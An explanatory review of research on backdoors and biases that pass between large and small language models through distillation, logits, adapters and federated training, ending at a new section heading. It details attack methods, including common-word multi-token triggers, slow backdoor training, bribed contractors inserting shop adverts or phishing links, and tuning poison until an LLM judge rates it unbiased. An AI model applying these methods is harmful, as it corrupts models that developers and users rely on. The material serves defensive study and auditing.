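# Poisoned and Manipulated Knowledge Passed Between Large and Small AI Models

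## What do large and small models pass to each other, and who could corrupt it?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and picks the next token. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those scores. A model's size is its number of parameters. *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts large models at billions to trillions of parameters and small ones at millions to a few hundred million. In practice the terms are relative, so a model with 8 billion parameters counts as large beside one with 3 billion, and many experiments use pairs of about that size.

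Large models cost a lot to run and usually sit in data centres. Small ones can run on a phone or a company's own server, next to private data that the owner will not upload. Developers therefore train small models on what large ones produce and, less often, use what small models have learned to improve large ones. Errors pass between models in the same way, and an attacker can introduce them deliberately. Poisoning means altering data, predictions or weights so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. How much an attacker can achieve depends a good deal on the form in which the knowledge is passed and how much of it the receiver can inspect.

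### The forms of transfer

Text is the simplest thing models pass to each other, and it mostly goes from large models to small ones. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a large model (the teacher), collects its answers and trains a small model (the student) to reproduce them. The receiver can read every word. But as Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, the text leaves out the teacher's confidence at each step, so the receiver can't tell which other words were nearly as likely.

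Logits, or the probabilities computed from them, fill that gap. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named distillation and tested it on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they raised a single constant for that class, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned the digit from the small probabilities of "three" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits. This is useful for building compact models, but it makes it harder to vet what a student learns by inspecting its training examples.

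Whether a student gets logits depends on its access to the teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) sorts distillation by what the teacher exposes: only its text, its text and logits, or its internal features. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute all of these. A hosted service may return only text, or probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

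In on-policy distillation, a newer practice that Song and Zheng (2026) review in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the student produces an answer and the teacher scores it token by token, so the guidance addresses the student's own mistakes. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) describes the method as a standard component of language-model post-training. The teacher's feedback can contain very little information. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version uses the teacher's probability only for the token the student chose, while fuller versions compare several likely tokens or the whole vocabulary. With a single token, the reward depends only on the ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities. In an example from *DIAL-OPD*, student and teacher probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 therefore yield the same reward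 as 0.0001 and 0.001, although the teacher gives the token a high probability in the first case and almost none in the second.

When several parties train a model together without pooling their data, they exchange weight changes. To save bandwidth, they often send an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The adapter is commonly a LoRA, stored as two thin matrices whose product changes the main model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank 8 adapter holds 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Clients send adapters to a server, and the server sends adapters back. The receiver has all of an adapter's numbers but can't tell from them what it does, so someone has to run it to find out.

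Small models can pass labels and scores to large ones. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SALT, a method in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model supplied target probabilities to a 2.8-billion-parameter model and picked out hard examples for it. In another case, a 125-million-parameter model scored documents by how well it could predict them, and the scores determined which documents models of one and three billion parameters trained on. A small model in this role is a weak supervisor. The larger model receives a number, or just a dataset with the rejected documents removed.

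Small models also pass draft tokens to large ones while generating an answer, in a process called speculative decoding. The small model proposes several tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities before accepting or rejecting each one, a check that the other receivers lack.

### The distillation loss, with a corrupted teacher

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. In distillation the loss often has two parts, combined as in *KDExplainer* (2021):

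loss = α · CE(y, q) + (1 − α) · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities for the next token and q for the student's. The cross-entropy CE(y, q) equals −log q(y), where y is the token in the training text; it is small when the student assigns a high probability to that token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all possible tokens, which is zero when p and q are identical. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

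Hinton and colleagues took y from the correct labels, and got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the part of the loss that uses y. When a student trains on a language model's answers, y is the token the teacher wrote. Both parts of the loss then come from the teacher, with no independent labels to correct its errors.

They also worked out how the probability-matching part pulls on the student. At ordinary settings its gradient on each of the student's logits is simply q − p. (They derived this for cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as the target, which Song and Zheng show differs from the KL term only by a constant.) Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a student that already matches an honest teacher. Then swap in a corrupted one:

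| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest teacher | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student, q | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Corrupted teacher, p | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient, q − p | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the first two tokens become less likely and the third more likely. One step of size 1 on the logits changes the student's probabilities to about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.13. With the KL term alone, the student stops changing only when its probabilities reach 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

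Both teachers rank token 1 first. If each always writes its likeliest token, their texts are identical at this position, so a reader can't detect the corruption by comparing them. If they sample from their probabilities instead, token 3 appears three times in ten rather than once in ten. The average pull on a student that trains on the sampled text is then the same (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), with more noise. Text can therefore carry this corruption too, but only if some of it is visible in the text.

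Adding the text part of the loss may not protect the student from a corrupted teacher. If the training text contains token 1, the text part alone gives a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). With α at one half, the weighted total is (−0.1, 0.15, −0.05), so token 3 still rises, whereas it would have fallen under the honest teacher. In this example, token 3 falls under the corrupted teacher only if α exceeds two thirds.

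A real student updates weights shared by every position rather than adjusting separate logits for each one. Altered predictions therefore have little effect individually but a large effect when thousands of them follow a consistent pattern.

### One round of a two-way exchange

Federated training is joint training in which the participants, called clients, keep their data and exchange predictions or weight changes through a server. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FedMKT*, used it to let large and small models teach each other. Their server held a model of 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment four clients held models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion, from four different families. Each client had private data, and everyone had the same public dataset. A round goes like this:

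1. Each client trains an adapter for its small model on its private data.
2. It runs the model over the public dataset, records the logits and the loss for every example, and uploads these pairs.
3. The server translates between vocabularies. One model may treat "utilize" as a single token where another has "util" and "ize", so the server matches tokens by the fewest changes of letters.
4. For each public example, the server picks the client with the lowest loss, and keeps that client's logits only if the loss is also lower than its own model's.
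5. It trains an adapter for the large model on a weighted mix of the public dataset's own answers and the logits it kept.
6. It runs the updated large model over the public dataset and sends the resulting logits and losses to every client.
7. Each client translates them back, keeps the examples on which the large model had the lower loss, and trains on those.

On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the server's model rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. Training it directly on everyone's pooled data gave 85.9%. The client with the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 70.4%, compared with 65.7% when it trained alone. The clients' logits can clearly influence the server model's weights, but the server's gain does not measure that influence exactly, because its model also trained on the public answers.

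Fan and colleagues added the selection in steps 4 and 7 because even a well-meaning client's knowledge can hurt the large model, and the large model's knowledge can hurt a client. The selection is a quality filter for honest participants. The published algorithm compares the losses that clients report, and the paper lists "spammers" among the clients as a problem it does not address.

A sister system, FedCoLLM, sends adapters instead of logits. In *Federated Co-tuning Framework for Large and Small Language Models*, Fan, Kang and colleagues (2024) describe how the server sends a shared adapter to all clients, each client trains it on private data and returns it, and the server averages the results. The averaged small model and the server's large model then distil into each other on an extra dataset that the server owns. Secure averaging protects the clients' privacy by hiding their individual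 contributions from the server, but this also makes a bad contribution harder to notice. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Federated Reasoning Distillation Framework with Model Learnability-Aware Data Allocation* that FedCoLLM needs models with the same architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), while FedMKT can connect models that differ in these respects.

### Who can interfere

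A model's owner has the most control. In the scenario that De Muri and colleagues study, an attacker alters a capable teacher, uploads it to a model-sharing platform and waits for others to distil from it. The attacker can guess which public datasets those users will choose. *BackWeak* (2025) assumes less. Its attacker releases the weights without knowing the later student's architecture, training method or exact data. Owners may also interfere defensively, to spoil unauthorised copies. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes how a company that sells access to its model can modify, corrupt or truncate answers before returning them. The company cannot see what customers do with the answers, so it cannot easily tell which ones are copying the model.

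Someone who contributes to the teacher's training data needs far less access. AI companies buy example answers from vendors, who hire thousands of contractors, many of them remote and barely supervised. Chaudhari and colleagues consider an attacker who bribes a few of these contractors to slip in biased examples. This attacker acts once, does not know the design of either model and never touches the student. A reviewer who notices a biased answer may mistake it for a matter of style.

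In joint training, each client controls what it uploads, and the server controls what every client downloads. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides participants into honest, semi-honest and malicious. A semi-honest participant follows the protocol but tries to infer the others' private data. FedMKT and FedCoLLM both assume a semi-honest server, so the threat they consider is snooping. That assumption excludes a server that deliberately sends false logits or a doctored adapter, which would reach every client at once.

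Finally, the operator of a relay could corrupt what the models pass to each other without owning either model. Many developers reach hosted models through a relay, also called an API router, which manages their access keys and switches between providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found malicious routers in real use, altering the commands that models issue to software tools or stealing secrets. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) notes that such tampering happens after the model has generated its response. Tests on the provider's model would therefore not detect it. Both papers deal with agents that act on the responses, but a developer who gathers training text through a relay runs the same risk.

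### Faults without an attacker

A student model's poor performance is weak evidence of sabotage, because models often pass on bad knowledge by accident. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's token numbers, so the two models must share a tokenizer, as the documentation in *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns. If their tokenizers differ, the same number can stand for different words, and the teacher's scores become meaningless. A good teacher can also be a poor match for a particular student. Guo and colleagues paired small client models with server models of 8, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found that a larger server did not reliably produce a better client.

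Wrong settings distort predictions more regularly than attacks usually do. Temperature is a number by which a model divides its logits before converting them to probabilities; higher values flatten the probabilities. If someone leaves the honest teacher from the example at temperature 2 when the student expects 1, its probabilities become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student's gradient is then about (0.18, −0.08, −0.10), so training raises token 3 here too. But a wrong temperature flattens every prediction by the same rule and never changes the order of the tokens, whereas the corrupted teacher moved token 3 past token 2. An attacker would more likely shift only particular tokens in particular contexts.

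That helps with diagnosis but does not settle it, because a careful attacker could imitate an accidental fault. The student model receives the same gradient whether the corruption was deliberate or accidental.

### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

Some attackers want to make a model less accurate overall. Ordinary accuracy tests will detect the damage if it is large, but they will not show who caused it.

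A steady bias is harder to notice because the model stays competent while its answers lean one way. In an example from Chaudhari and colleagues, a student model correctly summarises an angry product review, then recommends an invented shop, without any special input to trigger it. The attacker may want the bias to spread to as many tasks as possible, or to keep it to one task so that tests on the others don't reveal it.

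A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a combination of common words or a topic. Without it the model behaves normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour.

Researchers use two rates to measure a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 requests it should refuse, and the model complies with 150 when the trigger is added and 4 when it isn't. The attack success rate is then 75% and the false trigger rate is 2%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate so that the backdoor works, and a low false trigger rate so that nobody discovers it by accident.

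Real backdoors vary widely in how reliably they work and how well they stay hidden. De Muri and colleagues ran 300 harmful requests through six models that earlier researchers had backdoored to comply. One model complied with 93.3% of the requests when the trigger was present, but it was poorly hidden because it also complied with 12.7% when the trigger was absent. Another complied with only 23.3% when the trigger was present and 2.7% when it was absent, close to the unaltered model's rate of about 1%.

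A steady bias has no trigger, so its attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the bias appears. If a model recommends the invented shop in 60% of its summaries, the rate is 60%, but a tester must compare it with a clean model to know that this is abnormal. Testing for a backdoor requires the same comparison. When De Muri and colleagues distilled students from a teacher with no backdoor, the students still complied with about 10% of harmful requests, or about 20% if they had trained on mathematics problems. A tester who saw only the 20% could easily suspect a poisoned teacher, even though ordinary distillation had caused the student to refuse less often.

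## How does a backdoor or bias in a large model reach the small model trained on it?

A backdoored teacher behaves normally until its trigger appears in the input, so a student trained on its answers to clean prompts may never be exposed to the hidden behaviour. For this reason, distillation at first looked like a way to remove backdoors. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used it to repair image classifiers. They fine-tuned a copy of an infected network on a small set of clean images. With this copy as the teacher, they trained the infected network to match its attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a layer responds to most. Using clean images amounting to only 5% of the training data, the method removed backdoors planted by six different attacks, with little loss of accuracy.

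Later results were more mixed. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks* reports that the repaired networks still responded to the trigger too often to ignore and lost some accuracy. Its variant of the method cut the attack success rate by up to 94.85% compared with the original method. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) extended the idea to encoders, general-purpose image networks that other developers build classifiers on. Fine-tuned teachers and an attention-based loss gave the best balance between removing the backdoor and keeping the network accurate.

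In these repairs, the defender chooses the teacher and already suspects the student. When a developer distils a downloaded large model, however, the student starts clean and the teacher may be infected. Ordinary backdoors are often lost during distillation, so attackers have designed backdoors that survive it.

### Attacks that rehearse the distillation

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach that most later attacks on image classifiers copied. The attacker distils the teacher into a shadow model, which stands in for the future student. If the trigger fails on the shadow model, the attacker adjusts the trigger and tries again. This test is accurate only if the attacker knows which dataset the victim will use.

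*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. The attack, ATBA, starts with words that occur only in examples of the class the attacker wants and drops the most obvious ones, such as "good". It then trains the teacher and the shadow model together, repeatedly replacing trigger words with others that push the shadow model harder towards that class. The victim later distils the teacher on clean data.

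In Cheng and colleagues' main results, which cover nine students on five tasks, the trigger's success rate averaged 83% and ranged from 60% to nearly 100%. The success rate of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. But the attacker in this experiment had the victim's dataset and knew the general type of architecture the victim would use.

It is also unclear whether such triggers depend on a backdoor. A word that appears only in positive reviews will push any sentiment classifier towards "positive", even one that nobody has tampered with. Cheng and colleagues observed that their trigger kept some of its effect when the teacher was clean. *BackWeak* measured this for images by re-implementing the attack of Ge and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the trigger was added to images from other classes, a teacher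 with no backdoor assigned 94% of them to the attacker's class, and a student of that teacher assigned 96%. On a set of larger images, the trigger hardly affected clean models, but the attack reduced the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%, which any user would notice.

*BackWeak* also shows that a real backdoor can transfer. Its trigger is so faint that it moved at most 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the attacker's class in clean models. After the attacker slowly trained the trigger into the teacher, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities misclassified 93% to 99% of images with the trigger. The attacker and the victim used separate halves of the same image collection, so the attacker never saw the distillation data.

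The backdoor passed to the student more reliably when the attacker trained it into the teacher slowly. After fast training, the trigger worked on the teacher every time but on its student less than 4% of the time. *BackWeak* suggests that fast training gives the teacher a separate rule for triggered images and leaves its other predictions unchanged. Slow training changes the features the teacher uses for every image, so its probabilities on clean images also shift a little, and the student copies the shift. The teacher also lost two to three points of accuracy, too little to raise suspicion.

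*Taught Well Learned Ill* describes a backdoor that would escape tests on the teacher because it lies dormant there and becomes active only in the student, even when the distillation data are clean. *BackWeak* argues that this attack, too, relies on a trigger strong enough to fool clean models, and that the attacker trains the teacher to ignore it. In a simplified version of the attack, the success rate on the student passed 50% only with triggers that already overpowered a clean teacher, and it stayed near 2% with a faint trigger. The original, more elaborate attack may not have the same weakness. Still, anyone who finds a suspicious trigger in a student should test it on an unrelated clean model before blaming the teacher.

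### Common words in a rare combination

The backdoors almost disappeared when De Muri and colleagues distilled the six backdoored language models described earlier, which write free text and so have far more possible outputs than text classifiers. The students were clean copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on the teachers' logits on Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. With the trigger present, they complied with between 0.7% and 5.7% of harmful requests. The teacher that had complied with 93.3% produced a student that complied with 2.0%. For three of the six backdoors, adding the trigger did not raise the student's compliance rate.

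The rarity of the trigger words explains much of this. Attackers choose rare words so that users won't set off the backdoor by accident. The triggers occurred in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the student was rarely trained on the backdoored behavior.

De Muri and colleagues avoided this problem with T-MTB (transferable multi-token backdoor), whose trigger is three words that are each common in the expected distillation data but rarely appear together. The full trigger is rare enough that the teacher's answers look normal, but its individual words appear often in the student's training data. *INK* (2023) had applied a related idea to images, using natural image features as triggers. Ordinary photographs contain these features to varying degrees, so the teacher mislabels the student's data without anyone adding a pattern to it. The students responded to the trigger about as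 often as the teacher, and sometimes more often.

An example with invented numbers shows how a student can learn a backdoor from a teacher's logits even when the teacher's text looks clean. Suppose the teacher has learned to refuse any request that contains three particular words. For a request with none of them, it gives the opening of the refusal a probability of 1 in 100,000. One of the words alone raises this to 1 in 1,000. If a developer samples answers to 1,000 prompts with that one word, about one will be a refusal, too few to look suspicious. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, there will be none. The logits, however, reflect the hundredfold increase on all 1,000 prompts.

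A student that matches those logits learns a small push towards refusal from each of the three words. Pushes on a logit add up, and adding to a logit multiplies the odds. If each word multiplies the odds of refusing by 100, all three together multiply them by a million. Odds of 1 to 100,000 become 10 to 1, and the student refuses about 91% of the time, although it has never seen the three words together. The effects don't add up so neatly in real networks, but the experiments are consistent with this explanation. De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word and then put the examples back in stages. The more they put back, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one of the words, probably because these were by far the most numerous.

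The attacker has to guess which words will be common in the victim's data. In one experiment, the teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion. The attacker chose trigger words for one, two or all three of the datasets Alpaca, ShareGPT (real conversations with a chatbot) and CodeAlpaca (programming tasks). The table shows the share of harmful requests the student complied with when the trigger was present.

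| Datasets the attacker expected | Student trained on Alpaca | Student trained on ShareGPT | Student trained on CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 13.8% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| All three | 16.9% | 59.9% | 36.9% |

The widely quoted figure of about 60% is the highest result here, and most of the others are much lower. The 7.8% and 8.9% results are not evidence of a backdoor, because students of a clean teacher also complied with about 10% of harmful requests. Preparing for more datasets also has a drawback, as the first column shows. In their main experiments, which used the best triggers they could find, De Muri and colleagues did see the backdoor transfer to almost every dataset the attacker had not expected. They attribute this to the vocabulary that English datasets share.

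De Muri and colleagues also ran a test with a much lower baseline. The trigger makes the model answer in French, which a student of a clean teacher almost never does. A student from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained on the Alpaca dataset with a trigger designed for that dataset, answered in French 49.7% of the time with the trigger and 1.7% without it. A Mistral student with a Llama 2 teacher reached 68.6% and 3.3%, so teacher and student need not come from the same developer. The same pairs gave much less clear results on harmful requests. The Qwen student complied with 63.3% of them with the trigger and 45.3% without it, while the Mistral student complied with about 21% in both cases. The Mistral student had lost much of its safety training without acquiring a working backdoor. In the French test, triggers chosen for mathematics problems did not carry over well to other subjects.

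### The same prompts as text and as logits

If the logits carry the backdoor, students trained only on the teacher's text should mostly not acquire it. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers (Gemma is Google's family of open models) to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Every teacher refused these requests at least 98.5% of the time. Each student then learned from either the teacher's written answers or its logits on the same 3,000 general questions, none chosen to demonstrate the backdoor.

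With a trigger made of common words, students trained on text refused between 0% and 3% of triggered requests. Students trained on logits refused 69.0% (Qwen) and 85.5% (Gemma) when they were the same size as the teacher, and 19.0% and 56.5% when they were smaller. Size may not be the cause of this difference, because the same-size students also started from the weights the teacher had before its backdoor training, and a shared starting point matters a great deal in subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated data. Most of these figures also come from a single training run.

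The backdoor's measured success depended heavily on how the experimenters counted refusals. They had trained the teachers to refuse with one fixed sentence, and researchers usually count a backdoor as successful only if the model reproduces the target text. By that standard every student scored 0.0%, including the one that scored 85.5% on the paper's main measure, because the students refused in their own words. For the main measure, Mansurov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human readers on 98% of a sample of 50. A developer who searches a student's answers for the teacher's exact wording could miss the backdoor.

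Written answers can still transmit other properties. The same researchers trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, then distilled them into students using unrelated general questions. The students' average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1% whether they learned from text or from logits. One student's score did not change when it learned from the written answers of a teacher without this extra training. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training on a benchmark alters a teacher's output on all kinds of prompts, while a backdoor alters it only near the trigger. If so, a steady bias, which also shows in ordinary answers, should pass easily through text.

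### A bias that grows on the way

A backdoor or bias in a large model (the teacher) reaches a small one (the student) through the answers the student is trained on, and very little poisoned data is enough to introduce it. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a Gemma teacher with 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks, of which 25 (0.25%) contained an advertisement for an invented shop. They then trained a student with 2 billion parameters on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks. The attacker could sample prompts similar to those the student would learn from, but not the exact prompts.

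The attack has two versions. In targeted propagation, all the poisoned examples belong to one of the student's tasks, here summarising product reviews. An advert for the shop appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's summaries and 76.9% of the student's. It never appeared in either model's output on other tasks, even closely related ones such as summarising film reviews.

In untargeted propagation, the attacker tries to bias the model's answers across many kinds of task. With 50 poisoned examples spread over different tasks, the teacher advertised in 69.2% of its answers on the ten tasks the student trained on, and the student in 73.6%. On 50 tasks that neither model had trained on, the rate was 5.6% for the teacher and 33.4% for the student. When a Qwen teacher taught a Gemma student, the rates on unseen tasks were 1.6% for the teacher and 46.8% for the student.

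The evidence for amplification is stronger on unseen tasks than in the targeted attack. Results for the targeted attack varied by 7 to 10 points across three runs, so the rise from 69.4% to 76.9% could be chance, although students also exceeded their teachers with other biases and models. The jump on unseen tasks is far larger than the variation between runs, and the training sets may explain it. The teacher's training set contained 50 advertisements among 10,000 examples. If the teacher then inserted one into 69% of its answers, the student's training set contained about 3,450 among 5,000, across ten different tasks, which could have taught the student that advertising is a normal part of answering.

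Logits made little difference in this case. They raised the targeted rate by about 4 points, but on unseen tasks the student trained on text advertised more often (36.6% against 32.8%). The effect also appeared in other attacks. Phishing links appeared in 82.8% of the teacher's targeted answers and 92.2% of the student's. One teacher set children's poems in the United States without being asked 76.0% of the time, and its student did so 89.0% of the time. When the attack made models write password generators with predictable random numbers, the rates were 75.8% for the teacher and 88.5% for the student.

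Chaudhari and colleagues then checked whether common filters could have caught the poisoned examples before the teacher trained on them:

- **Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and filters discard texts that score high. The poisoned answers averaged 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1, so the filter would have preferred the poison.
- **Toxicity and bias detectors** look for abuse or for hostility towards social groups. A toxicity classifier gave both sets 0%. On a measure of sentiment, 61.4% of the clean answers counted as negative, because the reviews were complaints, against 32.9% of the poisoned ones.
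- **A language model as judge** rated each example for bias from 1 to 10. The poisoned examples scored low, and their scores looked just like those of clean tasks.

The last test somewhat favoured the attacker. One model had written the advertisement in each poisoned answer and another had rated how biased it looked, repeating this until the rating was low, so a similar judge was unlikely to flag the answers. Accuracy on general knowledge questions did not reveal the poisoning either, since poisoned and clean models scored about the same.

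All these filters look for text that is bad in general, and a polite recommendation at the end of a summary isn't. Chaudhari and colleagues instead propose rules for each task, such as forbidding review summaries from suggesting other products, but they did not test this. The student's developer may also be able to spot the manipulation more easily than the teacher's developer. Twenty-five advertisements are hard to find among 10,000 examples, but if seven in ten review summaries from a teacher mention the same unknown shop, a simple word count will show it. A word count would not work for the poems, which shared a setting rather than a phrase.

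### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the prompts

So far the student's prompts have been clean, but developers often collect prompts from the web or from users, and an attacker may be able to plant some that contain the trigger. A backdoor in the student could then have come from the teacher or from the prompts. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) separated these two sources.

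Researchers gave teachers from three model families a backdoor that makes the model refuse with one fixed sentence when a rare two-letter string appears in the prompt. The teachers had 3 or 4 billion parameters and the students 0.5 or 1 billion. Each student trained on the teacher's answers and logits for 3,000 prompts, 150 (5%) of which contained the string. The string appeared at a random place in the prompt in half of the experiments and at the end in the other half. For comparison, the researchers trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 with the string.

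A high refusal rate on the trigger does not prove that a student has inherited the teacher's backdoor, since it might refuse whenever it sees any odd string. Sumit and colleagues therefore tested each model with six other two-letter strings as controls. Selectivity is the refusal rate on the real trigger minus the average rate on the controls:

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅ + C₆) / 6

A is the refusal rate with the trigger, and each C is the refusal rate with one control string. Selectivity is 1 if the model refuses only on the trigger and 0 if it refuses at the same rate on all seven strings, however high that rate is.

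Among the Qwen models trained with the string at a random place, the teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of prompts with a control, a selectivity of 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of 0.16 − 0.19 = −0.03. The students also refused 12% of prompts with no added string. They had picked up a general tendency to refuse, not a specific response to the trigger. A tester who compared only the 16% with a clean model's rate might wrongly report a weak backdoor.

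| Family and position of the string | Teacher | Student with teacher | Student without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The table shows selectivity, averaged over three teachers. With the string at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned prompts and their answers alone, without a teacher, almost as well as they did from full distillation. The Llama students became far more precise than their teachers, which also refused on most of the control strings. A trustworthy teacher would not have protected the Llama and Gemma students if the attacker controlled both the planted prompts and their answers. In *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*,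 Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with images. Poisoned distillation data gave the student a backdoor even though the teacher was clean.

Qwen's student, the smallest of the three, learned nothing useful without its teacher. To see what the teacher contributed, Sumit and colleagues trained a third kind of student on the teacher's text without its logits. When the trigger string came at the end of the prompt, this student refused 62% of the time, compared with about 10% for the student without a teacher and 95% for the one that also had logits. The text-only student and the student without a teacher had seen identical refusals on the 150 poisoned prompts. Their training data differed only in the answers to the other 2,850 prompts, and those answers were harmless in both cases.

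The teacher's unpoisoned answers therefore helped the student learn the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues think this is because a smaller related model can imitate a model's text more easily than human writing, which leaves the student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. They have not tested this, but suggest doing so by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

When the string was in a random position, the teacher mattered for both Llama and Gemma. This may be because a string at the end always has the same surroundings, while a string in the middle appears in 150 different contexts, which makes the pattern harder to learn from examples alone.

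A student's backdoor may also depend more on the trigger's position in the prompt than its teacher's does. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger string at the end of prompts still refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the string in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of prompts with the string in the middle, but 85% to 88% with it at the end. An auditor who tested the trigger only in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

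Distillation can also make a backdoor broader. When the trigger was an ordinary sentence at the end of the prompt, Qwen students refused 96% of the time, almost as often as their teachers. But their refusals on other, harmless sentences rose from 45% to 56%. A broader backdoor is easier to discover by accident, but it does more damage to users who never meant to trigger it.

### What makes transfer more likely

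Exposure to the trigger, or to parts of it, has the largest effect. Sumit and colleagues varied the number of poisoned prompts for Qwen with the trigger string at the end. Selectivity was about 0.01 with 60 poisoned prompts, 0.51 with 150, and hardly higher with 300. They could not tell whether the number or the percentage of poisoned prompts mattered, a distinction that is important for much larger datasets. With no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in all three model families.

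De Muri and colleagues, who used logits, saw almost no transfer of rare triggers to students that had seen no triggered examples. Mansurov and colleagues' students had seen none either, but some still responded to rare triggers when trained on logits. The rate was 41.5% to 46.0% for the larger Gemma student and 6.5% to 17.0% for the Qwen students.

Several differences in method could explain this. Mansurov and colleagues trained only on logits, while Sumit and colleagues gave half the weight to the text. The highest rates came from a student that shared its starting weights with the teacher, and Sumit and colleagues had no such students. They also counted only answers that began with the exact refusal sentence, so their near-zero results don't rule out refusals worded differently. By that standard, every student in Mansurov and colleagues' study would have scored zero. De Muri and colleagues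 did use a judge, but their target was compliance with harmful requests, which may be harder to teach a safety-trained student than refusal. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, we can't safely assume that clean prompts stop every rare trigger.

Training on text instead of logits protects well against a backdoor if the prompts are clean. It protects less well if the attacker has planted prompts. In that case, Qwen's students learned most of the backdoor from text. Training on text hardly protects against a steady bias, and it also gives up the advantages of logits.

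The evidence on model families is harder to interpret. Biases and the French backdoor passed between models from different developers, so using a student from another family does not rule out transfer. Sumit and colleagues found large differences between families, but the models also differed in size and earlier training, and the Qwen student was half the size of the others. These results cannot show whether Qwen models are more resistant or small models are.

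Attackers need to know less about the victim's data than it first seemed. Ge and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the victim's dataset, as did Cheng and colleagues. The attacker in De Muri and colleagues' study needed only a list of likely public datasets, and *BackWeak* needed only images of a similar kind. Chaudhari and colleagues' attacker needed some typical prompts and a way to insert 25 examples into the teacher's training data. Distilling on private prompts makes it harder for an attacker to choose a trigger that appears in them, but common English words will still appear, and a steady bias does not depend on a trigger.

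Sumit and colleagues recommend that auditors test the teacher and student on the same inputs with the trigger, with control strings, and with neither. They also recommend placing the strings at several positions in the input and training a comparison student without the teacher. These tests can show where a backdoor came from, but only if the auditors know the trigger. Backdoor scanners search the finished model for unknown triggers.

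## Can a trait pass through training data that shows no sign of it?

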